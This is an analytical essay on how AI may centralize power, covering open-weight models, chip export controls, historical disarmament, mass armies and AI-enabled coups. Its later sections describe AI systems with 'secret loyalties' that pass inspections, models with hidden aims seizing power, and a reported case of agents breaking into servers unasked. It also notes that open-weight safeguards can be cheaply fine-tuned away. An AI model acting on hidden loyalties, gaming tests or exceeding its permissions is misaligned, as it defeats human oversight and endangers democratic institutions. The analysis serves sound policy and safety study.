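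Software for weapons already in service is quicker to change. An army could improve its drones' target recognition within days, and the benefit would be permanent if it won the war before the enemy caught up. The war on Iran shows how difficult it can be to win that quickly. It began about three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. By mid-June anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI found similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. The free model did not make the two sides equal, but Iran was still fighting months after it became available.

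Faster progress could leave even more of a lead unused. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down whatever does not speed up with it, including human decisions and official timetables. It gives the example of the US drug regulator, which held a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. Research that needs slow or expensive experiments would also speed up less than mathematics or computer science. If a frontier model's abilities doubled every two months while a missile still took five years, the leader would have an enormous technical advantage, but most of it would never reach the battlefield. AI might eventually speed up factory construction too, and procurement would then start to resemble software.

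### How followers keep up

Open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier partly because their developers learn from the leaders. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the stronger model has solved 100,000 programming problems and written out its reasoning, the developer gets 100,000 worked examples without having to work out the solutions.

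Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes an April memorandum in which the White House accused foreign developers of distilling models without permission. The White House argued that the resulting models seem comparable to the originals only on selected tests and do not match their full performance. Lebovic replies that this was true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability.

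K3's results in July fit the White House's view better. *The Decoder's Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible explanation for the model's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking, so their answers would contain few complete attacks to learn from. But GLM-5.3 did much better soon afterwards, so either models can learn more from distillation than the White House thought or Chinese developers have other methods.

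Followers have other ways to catch up, which also illustrate Gerschenkron's advantage of backwardness. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the focus on distillation overlooks training environments, simulated tasks where a model practises and a program checks the result. The leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. Followers can also read published research and hire people who know which approaches worked.

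Each of these routes could become harder. A developer cannot distil a model that its owner keeps private. Lambert expects open models to struggle as the frontier moves into fields such as law and health care, where useful data is harder to obtain than computer code. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, an increase in the lag from six months to nine would raise the frontier's lead from a factor of 2.4 to 3.8.

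More efficient training helps followers and leaders in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of capability, from a performance effect, which lets each developer build a more capable model with the compute it has. If the compute needed for a given level falls to a third in a year, roughly the rate given in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a model that cost $300 million to train costs $100 million a year later. A developer with $100 million can then build what only a richer one could build the year before, while a developer with $300 million can build a model that would have cost $900 million.

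The smaller developer in this example is always one year behind. If efficiency improved ninefold a year instead, it would be only six months behind, even though its rival would still have three times the compute. Faster progress that everyone shares therefore shortens the lag without reducing the leader's advantage in compute.

### When AI does AI research

The lead could grow much faster if progress is not shared. Developers use AI models in their own research, and the leader can use a better model than anyone else has, including one it has not released. Each model then helps build the next.

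The gap in capability between two developers could grow a lot without the lag changing much. In a simple example, two developers start four months apart, and the length of task their models can do doubles with every four months of progress at today's speed. The leader's models can therefore do tasks twice as long as the follower's. AI then makes the leader's research twice as fast as today's and the follower's one and a half times as fast. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at today's speed and the follower 18, so the gap has grown from four months of progress to ten. The leader's models can now do tasks almost six times as long as the follower's. But the leader makes ten months of progress in five months, so the lag has risen only from four months to five.

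AI research also has a short conversion time, because a better model is itself the gain and the leader can immediately use it to help develop the next one. The main physical requirement is chips for experiments, and the leading developers already have more of them than most followers.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can replace human researchers, a century of technological progress could take less than a decade. Its reason is that total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster than the amount humans can do. This forecast is about total progress, and how far followers lag behind the leader depends on other factors. Open-weight models can do research too, and if the leader sells access to its best model, followers can distil it or use it. Experiments might also run short of compute,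 in which case better models would add little speed. The lags of 2026 do not show whether the lead is widening, because the leader could have stronger models that nobody outside the laboratory has tested.

Rapid progress strengthens centralization between states most where the leader can act within months, especially in espionage and AI research. It helps much less if the leader needs new factories or ships, and followers who are content with months-old abilities need only pay to run a copied model. The leader is usually a company, so a government benefits only if the company shares its models early enough.

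Within a state, conversion times can be very short because a ruler already has police and informers. A government with a better model than its citizens could search their messages, identify the organizers of an opposition movement and arrest them within a week. Those organizers would still be in prison a few months later, when the rest of the movement downloads an equally good model.

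## Weapons can be confiscated and copied files cannot

Rulers who gained from new weapons also took weapons away from people who might use them against the state. A lord who lost his fortress had to build another before he could defy the king again, and the king would see it being built. A government has much less chance of confiscating its rivals' copies of an open-weight model.

### Swords and castles

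In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord completing Japan's unification, forbade farmers to own swords, bows, spears, guns or any other weapon. He explained in his edict that armed farmers held back taxes and rose in revolt. Local lords collected the weapons, and Hideyoshi promised to turn the metal into nails and bolts for a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, so that the former owners would benefit in the next life as well. One county in Kaga province handed over nearly 4,000 items, mostly blades. But villagers kept many guns for hunting and for scaring animals away from crops, and a century later Japan's rulers were still making villages register them.

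In France, castles and walled towns had sheltered rebels through decades of civil war. In July 1626 Louis XIII and his chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu, ordered the demolition of fortifications that did not guard a frontier. The Protestant port of La Rochelle surrendered in 1628 after a siege of more than a year, and the crown pulled down its walls. A settlement the next year let French Protestants keep worshipping but took away their fortified towns. Great nobles could still raise armies, as they did in the Fronde revolts of 1648 to 1653, but they had fewer strongholds to retreat to. The crown kept its own border fortresses, much like the rulers further east whose walls Mangini and Petroff mapped.

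Nobody can hide a fortress, and rebuilding one takes years and a lot of money. A farmer can hide a sword under the floor, but each sword officials melt down leaves one fewer, and replacing it takes iron and a smith. Officials can also compare the number they collect with the number they expected to find. Confiscation therefore doesn't have to be perfect, because a search that misses one weapon in a hundred leaves the villagers with only a hundredth of their arms.

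### Why a released model stays released

Suppose a thousand people each have a sword and the police find 99% of the swords. Ten are left. If the same people each have a copy of a model, the police have to find every copy, because the owner of the last one can turn it back into a thousand. With an independent 99% chance of finding each copy, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.99^1000

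or about 99.996%. Even if the police find each copy with a probability of 99.9%, at least one survives 63% of the time.

People also modify the copies. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that developers have built more than 200,000 models from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Someone who renames a modified copy and builds it into another product may leave no sign of where the copy came from.

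People on both sides of the debate about open weights accept that nobody can undo a release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the point after President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, when open-weight models were far weaker. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) made it again about advanced models. The main open letter in favour of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft and other companies, 2026), concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

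A government can quickly cut off access to a closed model, as the US Commerce Department did in June when it restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) says Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown the day after the order. The department needed only one letter because the weights every customer used were on machines that Anthropic controlled.

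That arrangement also makes a closed model's safeguards harder to escape. The developer can watch requests, block some of them and close a customer's account. None of these checks apply to someone who runs the weights at home. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse certain requests, which anyone who has the file can undo by fine-tuning the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars of compute. An attacker also has no reason to install a safer version if the developer publishes one later.

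### What weak groups keep

A small state or rebel group that has downloaded a model keeps the capabilities the model had when it was downloaded. If soldiers capture its computers, the state or group can load another copy onto new ones.

In the earlier example of the contest formula, a richer government had an 80% chance of winning if its opponents also held the model and a 94% chance if they did not. If the government could confiscate its opponents' copies, much as Louis XIII destroyed castles, it could raise its chance to 94%. Because it can't, centralization is weaker, both within the state and between large states and small ones.

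But the opponents' copy of the model stays at a fixed level, while the government can move on to better models. The opponents also need chips to run their copy. If the government seized those chips instead of the files, the opponents couldn't use the model, and the government would be back at 94%.

### Control moves to the chips

Chips have the properties that made castles and cannon easy to control. Few companies can make the best ones, each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a large data centre needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide. Customs officers can also stop a shipment at a port, which leaves the buyer with fewer chips.

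The United States had restricted the export of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule intended to close that route took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China.

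Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Data centres that share work count as one, so an operator cannot get under the limit by splitting a site in two. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government fears buyers will pass chips on, but exempts qualifying American companies there.

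Seven hundred and sixty H100s are far too few for a company to compete with the leading developers, but Hyperstack needed only 32 to run Kimi K3. A Chinese company could stay under the threshold and still have 23 such installations in one data centre. The rule therefore restricts training new models and running huge numbers of copies of existing ones much more than it restricts using a copied model at all. It does nothing about a criminal gang with one rack of chips, or about the millions of gaming cards that can run smaller models.

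The rule also applies when somebody changes the use of chips that have already left the United States. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies before the rule was published have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The US government can't easily seize chips in another country, but it can threaten to block future deliveries, which a data centre needs to stay competitive.

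The same rule removed an export category for the weights of AI models. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025 for some closed models, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that it excluded models whose weights were already public. In May 2025 the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the wider rule containing the category. Five months before removing the category, the same department had made Anthropic shut off two models, so the government had not entirely given up on controlling them. But in both 2026 cases officials acted on a company or a shipment of chips, which they could reach, and left published files alone.

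### Control moves to the users

Another way to deal with a file that nobody can recall is to identify its users and forbid some of them to use it. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compared these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

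The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove than radios. An engineer can find a radio on a tower and take it down, but finding every product that contains a modified model is much harder, and replacing the models can take months. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and an American programme to build open-weight models that can compete with the Chinese ones.

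The Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies in October, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Lawfare describes talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions were "on the table". Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government was relying on narrower measures than a general ban.

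Lists and procurement bans work on people who obey the law. An airline or a defence contractor will submit a bill of materials because it has contracts to lose. The chairmen also describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. An attacker like that will ignore disclosure rules. These measures therefore help a government monitor and control its own companies much more than the groups most likely to fight it. Japan's gun registers had a similar weakness, but a village could not copy a gun the way an attacker can copy a model file.

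To reach the remaining users, a government would have to inspect private computers or require data centres to report what their customers run. A ruler could use either power for other purposes, especially with AI to read the results. A country that set out to stop hackers might end up supervising everyone who owns a powerful computer much more closely.

### The case for publishing

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed the open letter of 24 July, which responded to the prospect of such restrictions. They argue that open weights let businesses and public institutions use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and keep control of their own data without depending on one supplier. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and lets a few providers control critical technology. On security, they say that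 attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one developer would miss.

Many of the signatories make money from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips, and other signatories build products on models they did not have to train. Their argument about defenders still has some support, since Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate the attack on its servers in July. The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When a researcher finds a flaw in a program, most users want the corrected version, but if the flaw is that a model can help design a weapon, the people who want the weapon will keep the old version.

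Governments can regulate open-weight models without banning them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. Anthropic did not sign the letter and said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. The lobbying continued into December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

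### Who has to wait

If nobody can recall a model after release, the surest way to restrict it is to withhold it in the first place. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of what that achieves. A developer has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and keeps it closed. Other people then look for a substitute by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through a middleman or waiting for a similar foreign release. Each group finds one at a constant rate of h per year, so the chance that it has a substitute after t years is

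1 − e^(−h × t)

and its expected wait is 1/h years. Commey's baseline gives sophisticated attackers, such as spy agencies and organized criminals, a rate of 0.95. Ordinary defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software, have a rate of 0.70. Casual attackers have few other routes, so their rate is close to zero.

| Group | Rate (h) | Expected wait | Chance of a substitute within a year |
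|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Casual attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0% |

Restricting a model's weights most delays groups that have no other way to get a substitute. In the baseline, defenders wait about four and a half months longer than the attackers they fear most. Publishing the weights would help defenders more than those attackers, because defenders are less likely to have a substitute already, but it would help casual attackers most.

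Commey then compares four policies: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost none. In the baseline, early access for defenders does best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Permanent control does clearly worse, and release with almost no safeguards does worst. Safeguards help even though experts can remove them, because Commey assumes they deter 62% of casual misuse and hinder only 13% of defensive work.

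Early access is useful only if the selected defenders protect their systems before attackers find a substitute. In the baseline, defenders need about five months on average, and the model's best head start, 1.72 years, lets them finish first 72% of the time. If defenders needed two years on average and attackers needed three months, a one-year head start would succeed only 11% of the time.

Restriction can still be the better policy when casual misuse would be severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes. The case for it is also stronger if a model is much more useful for attack than for defence, or if weights that nobody can withdraw risk causing lasting harm. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, release mainly helps the attackers. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability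 after a year as to the defenders'.

All these rates are unmeasured assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of them, and permanent control came out best in 18%. When he allowed a wider range of values, the share rose to 32%, almost level with safeguarded release at 33%. These percentages depend on which values he chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Given the measured lag of several months, anyone who can run a foreign open-weight model may have a shorter wait than in the baseline. But Commey warns that a particular hospital or spy agency can't necessarily use a comparable model on the day it is released.

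The same reasoning applies to large and small states. A large state can train its own model or send spies to steal one, while a small state may have to wait for someone to publish one. If their rates were 0.95 and 0.70, withholding would leave the large state 11 percentage points more likely to have the capability after a year. An opposition movement with no laboratory or spies would be even further behind. Withholding therefore centralizes power between and within states, even when it is the safer choice.

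### A ban after the first disaster

Scott Alexander, who is neutral about open weights, expects governments to ban them eventually. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public hates paying to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly after one, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He predicts that the government will panic and ban everything after criminals use open-weight models to cause billions of dollars of damage, or after somebody kills two people with an AI-assisted anthrax letter. He expects the first such attack to be small because most bioterrorists so far have killed nobody, and AI will make bioterrorism twice as deadly before it makes it a thousand times as deadly.

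Alexander acknowledges the main weakness in this argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there might be no attack between the first stage and the last. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm people. Events so far have not supported the second reply. WannaCry did billions of dollars of damage, but governments did not give up their own stores of attack software. Seven weeks after the breaches in South Korea, the House chairmen were asking for limits on where Americans use Chinese models and for more American open-weight models. People might well react more strongly to deaths at home than to financial losses abroad.

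A ban would also come too late for the model that caused the disaster, because copies would still exist. It could only stop the release of better models, and only in participating countries. Commey points out that American chip controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, and that China's rules for AI services give China no power over copies abroad. An American ban would leave the rest of the world downloading Chinese models, which is also Just Security's objection to restricting American developers. But the Chinese government could end that supply, and the House chairmen cite reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

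If every country that trains strong models stopped publishing them, free models would stay at the level of the last release while closed ones improved. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, closed models could handle hacking tasks about 34 times as long after two years. Only governments and a few licensed companies would have those models. Small states would depend on a few suppliers for anything better than the old files, and citizens would depend on their own governments. Anyone could still use the old files to break into any computer whose owner had not updated it.

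## Replacing soldiers

The rulers who confiscated swords and pulled down castles needed soldiers to do it. Soldiers can refuse an order, desert or demand something in return for their service, and this remained true as weapons advanced from the musket to the tank. If AI models operate the weapons, a ruler may need far fewer people and have less reason to bargain with them.

### Railways and the mass army

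The number of soldiers a state can use has changed with technology before. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. A great power at war had 95,000 troops on average in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. Much of the early growth only kept pace with population, and the share of people under arms stayed between 1.6% and 1.8% for three centuries. It then doubled to 3.4% in the twentieth century.

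Onorato and colleagues attribute the change mainly to railways. Soldiers could walk to a battle, but somebody had to carry their supplies, so most armies took food from the land they crossed. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. France was the first country to make significant use of railways in a war, during its 1859 campaign in Italy. After 1859, great powers at war had on average about 2 million more troops than before, and the share of their people under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. There was no comparable jump across the great powers after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army.

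Later technology had the opposite effect. Once missiles could hit distant targets precisely, an army no longer had to bring as many men within range of the enemy, and a large force became an easier target. After 1970, about when effective cruise missiles appeared, the share of people under arms fell by 2 percentage points, almost to its pre-1859 level.

The evidence is weaker for missiles than for railways. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the countries that built cruise missiles were building nuclear weapons too. Governments that already wanted smaller armies may have bought missiles for that reason. The two world wars account for much of the peak in army size, and leaving both out changes the results. Mass armies may not be gone for good, since Russia and Ukraine both called up hundreds of thousands of people after 2022 despite having precision weapons.

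### Did military service win votes?

Mass armies took in people whom governments had previously not conscripted. Until the late nineteenth century, most conscription systems let wealthier men buy a substitute or claim an exemption. Austria ended such privileges in 1868 and Russia in 1874. A government that needed nearly every young man had a reason to keep them willing to serve. The idea that fighters can claim political rights dates back at least to the fifth century BC, when a Greek pamphlet said it was fair for the poor of Athens to hold power because they rowed its warships.

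Ordinary people made some of their political and economic gains around the time that states were drafting large armies. Britain began conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting teenagers for the war in Vietnam. Around the time of the large wars of the twentieth century, the richest people's share of income also fell steeply and governments began to tax them more heavily. Many scholars trace the welfare state to the same wars.

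But these links do not prove that soldiers won the reforms by bargaining. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies at war had a larger share of their people under arms than other states, by about 1.3 percentage points after controlling for wealth and population, perhaps because people who already have the vote are more willing to fight. War also destroys factories and houses, which lowers the incomes of the rich even if nobody bargains with them.

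In many cases, military service brought few rights. Russia had no elected national parliament until 1906, three decades after it made conscription universal. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet southern states kept most of them from voting until 1965. Soldiers sometimes gained something other than votes. The Chinese communists recruited peasants in the 1940s while redistributing landlords' land, but never held a competitive national election.

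People kept the vote when armies shrank. The United States, for example, ended its draft in 1973 and continued to hold elections. Mass service probably helped people win rights in some countries, but they could keep those rights without it. However, a professional army of a few hundred thousand still consists of people who can refuse to fire on a crowd, while an army of robots might have nobody who could refuse.

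### When the number of soldiers stops mattering

In the contest formula, military strength is L^α × R^λ, where L is the number of soldiers and R is revenue. If machines replace soldiers, the manpower exponent α falls towards zero, because extra people no longer add much strength.

Take a populous, poor state with nine times as many soldiers as a small, rich neighbour. The neighbour has three times the revenue, and λ is 1. The odds in favour of the populous state are

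9^α ÷ 3

| Manpower exponent (α) | Odds for the populous state | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.58 to 1 | 37% |
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Although neither side's army or wealth has changed, the populous state goes from clear favourite to clear underdog because its soldiers no longer make up for its lack of money.

This may understate the change, because the number of fighters could still matter when the fighters are robots. Suppose both states spend the same share of revenue on robots and pay the same price for each, so that the number they own is proportional to revenue. Putting robots in the place of soldiers gives a strength proportional to

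R^α × R^λ = R^(α + λ)

The exponent that applied to manpower now applies to revenue. With α and λ both at 1, revenue has an exponent of 2, so the rich state is nine times as strong and the populous state's chance drops to 10%. If the populous state builds robots for a third of what its neighbour pays, the two sides have equal numbers and its chance returns to 25%.

Between states, replacing soldiers helps those with a lot of money and factories for their population. The largest economies gain most in absolute terms, but a small rich country could also hold out against a populous neighbour, much as Venice once did by hiring soldiers. Ukraine has some of the same incentive to replace soldiers, since Russia has several times its population. But Ukraine is also poorer than Russia, so it can replace men with machines on a large scale only with foreign money or very cheap machines.

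Within a state, the ruler is like the small rich country and the citizens are like the populous poor one. Rebels have usually had less money than the government and hoped to make up for it with numbers, including soldiers who changed sides, so a lower α makes their numbers less of an advantage.

### How many people a coup needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

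Armies will replace soldiers with AI because they fear losing to a rival that does. In a crisis, they may do so before anyone has settled whom the AI should obey. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask for the AI's obedience. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

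Someone plotting a coup would not need to control every robot. In past coups, a few battalions were enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. After the coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace striking workers, and later even the allies who had helped him take power.

A weapon might also obey somebody outside the chain of command. Forethought uses the term "secret loyalty" for an AI system that appears to serve an institution while really working for one person. The head of an AI company that had replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI systems could order those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which could do the same to its successor. An army might eventually buy weapons designed by such models. Its inspectors would test the weapons at the end of this process, when the models could already be very good at passing tests.

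Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 Forethought described the results as basic and easy to discover. A plotter with no secretly loyal models might instead hack the robots, which would be easier if most of them ran similar software with the same flaws. Or a company with a huge lead in AI and its own automated factories might secretly build an army.

Forethought says that all this requires AI much more capable than that of 2025, and that most of the military routes also require armies to have deployed autonomous weapons widely. It describes what could happen under those conditions but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Its central point, that fewer people would have to cooperate, is less speculative.

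Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, each has a 90% chance of obeying, and a single refusal stops it. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If the coup needs only three officers, that chance rises to about 73%, so a refusal is less likely to stop it. These figures illustrate only the direction of the effect, because real officers influence one another and a coup can survive some refusals.

Robots running the same model are even less independent than officers. Given the same order in similar circumstances, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the responses of a thousand robots may amount to little more than one decision. This could make them safer than soldiers if their training reliably led them to refuse illegal orders. If it didn't, a plotter would not need to persuade anyone else.

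Several of Forethought's remedies would again require separate decisions. An army could buy its systems from several developers, require more than one official to approve large operations, and put different groups of robots under different officers. It could also add a simple off switch that does not depend on the model's judgment. Training robots to refuse illegal orders is harder, because commanders may not trust a weapon to decide what is legal, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about it. A leader planning a coup would try to remove these safeguards beforehand, although Forethought thinks some would be difficult for one person to undo.

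### The night of 3 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly can demand an end to martial law, so Yoon sent soldiers and police to stop it from voting. The Constitutional Court later found that he had told commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough lawmakers had gathered to vote, according to Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), a translation of the ruling. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, contradicted Yoon's lawyers by testifying that Yoon gave him such an order directly.

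The soldiers' helicopters had to cross restricted airspace over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused them permission three times because they would not say clearly why they were coming. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, says this delayed them by 40 minutes. They arrived at 23:40, 82 minutes before the Assembly voted to end martial law at 01:02. Without the delay, they would have had about two hours to stop the vote.

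Other officers resisted on legal grounds. The legal director of the army's 1st Corps reported that her unit's orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, though other corps did. Seven lawyers at the Defense Counterintelligence Command objected to a plan to seize the election commission's servers. Soldiers who reached the Assembly broke windows but did not fire. Three days later, OPB's *After trying to impose martial law* (2024) reported that the military had refused the defence minister's order to remove and detain lawmakers.

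Much of what happened fell short of refusal. In September 2026 a court sentenced five former commanders, including Kwak, to between nine and eighteen years in prison for sending troops and organizing teams to arrest politicians (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). Troops also entered the election commission's headquarters and took the phones of staff on duty. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 (Connor, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*, 2026), and his appeal was still pending in September.

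Even the best-known act of resistance is disputed. Won credits Colonel Cho Sung-hyun with telling his troops not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly. One special prosecutor considered his conduct passive or a refusal and did not charge him. A second team later indicted him, alleging that he had sent his unit towards the Assembly with batons and had not promptly withdrawn it after hearing the order to remove lawmakers. According to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, his lawyers say that he took the operation for an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and held his troops back on purpose.

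South Korea's Constitutional Court said the Assembly could vote so quickly only because of "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police". *Testing Democratic Resilience* (Won, 2025) also describes soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. In 1952, by contrast, the country's president ignored the Assembly's vote to lift martial law.

Yoon's plan therefore ran into delays, legal objections and soldiers who did less than he had ordered. An army that automated the same jobs would find it hard to keep all of these checks. An AI system controlling the airspace could have enforced the rule about stating a purpose as firmly as Colonel Kim did, but a president who controlled its instructions could have changed the rule that evening. Robots at the Assembly would have held back only if somebody had trained them to.

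### How far replacement has gone

Machines have taken over some of the most dangerous jobs in Ukraine. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in February that they were holding more and more of the front line. In one attack near Dobropillya, three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns killed a five-man Russian squad. People controlled all five machines remotely, with no Ukrainian soldiers on the scene, according to *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026). Noone wrote at the end of September that the use of ground robots to hold and retake positions had accelerated over the previous six months.

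*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a larger attack, which Russian drones defeated. Axe expected the loss to matter little because Ukraine was building ground robots by the tens of thousands. A general who loses 28 robots can order more, without having to answer to soldiers' families or keep the rest of a unit willing to fight.

The robots can also do some of their own driving. In late November, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) described one that covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, on a route troops had scanned beforehand, while its crew watched for mines and Russian drones. A few days later, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reported a longer mission using equipment from the Ukrainian company Tencore. The company called the mission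 the first of its kind in the world, although in November it had said only that an earlier one was "maybe" the first. *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (Militarnyi, 2026) describes the system as being for autonomous navigation.

In these missions the AI steered, but soldiers still had to prepare the route or watch for danger. The army that Forethought describes would fight without people, so its AI would also have to choose targets, react to an enemy's tricks and decide what to do when its orders no longer made sense.

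AI can greatly reduce the number of people a plotter needs without replacing all of them. If each operator controls one armed robot, a plotter who needs 500 robots also needs 500 willing operators. If AI does enough of the work for one person to supervise 20 robots, the plotter needs only 25 operators and could choose them for their loyalty.

### Who could still refuse

A robot army would still depend on the people who build the robots, charge their batteries, bring them ammunition and repair them, and those people could go on strike. A strike would be a strong check in a long war, because an army that loses machines every day needs a steady supply of new ones. It would be a much weaker check in a coup. The Assembly in Seoul voted to lift martial law two hours and 35 minutes after Yoon declared it, and a strike at a robot factory would have made no difference in that time.

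Workers could refuse earlier, while building the machines, but they may not know how a future ruler will use the machines. For example, a ruler can use robots bought for border defense to surround a parliament. Forethought expects AI eventually to do factory work and repairs too, and cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Until robots can do that work reliably, a ruler who has seized power still needs mechanics and engineers to cooperate.

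The AI itself might also disobey. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers although nobody had asked them to. A plotter might hesitate to rely on such a system, which could prevent some coups. But a badly controlled model might disobey a lawful order as readily as an illegal one, whereas Colonel Kim had a rule to apply. Forethought adds that a model with hidden aims could help a plotter take power and then seize it for itself. Developers are trying to make models follow instructions more reliably, and if they succeed, this accidental obstacle to coups will disappear.

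### The same software without the robots

Open weights prevent a ruler from being the only person with a capable model. Opponents can use the same model to plan, look for flaws in the army's software, or work out whether an order is legal. Forethought recommends sharing strategic abilities widely for this reason, though it would keep the ability to develop weapons away from the public. Opponents would still be some months behind a ruler with access to frontier models.

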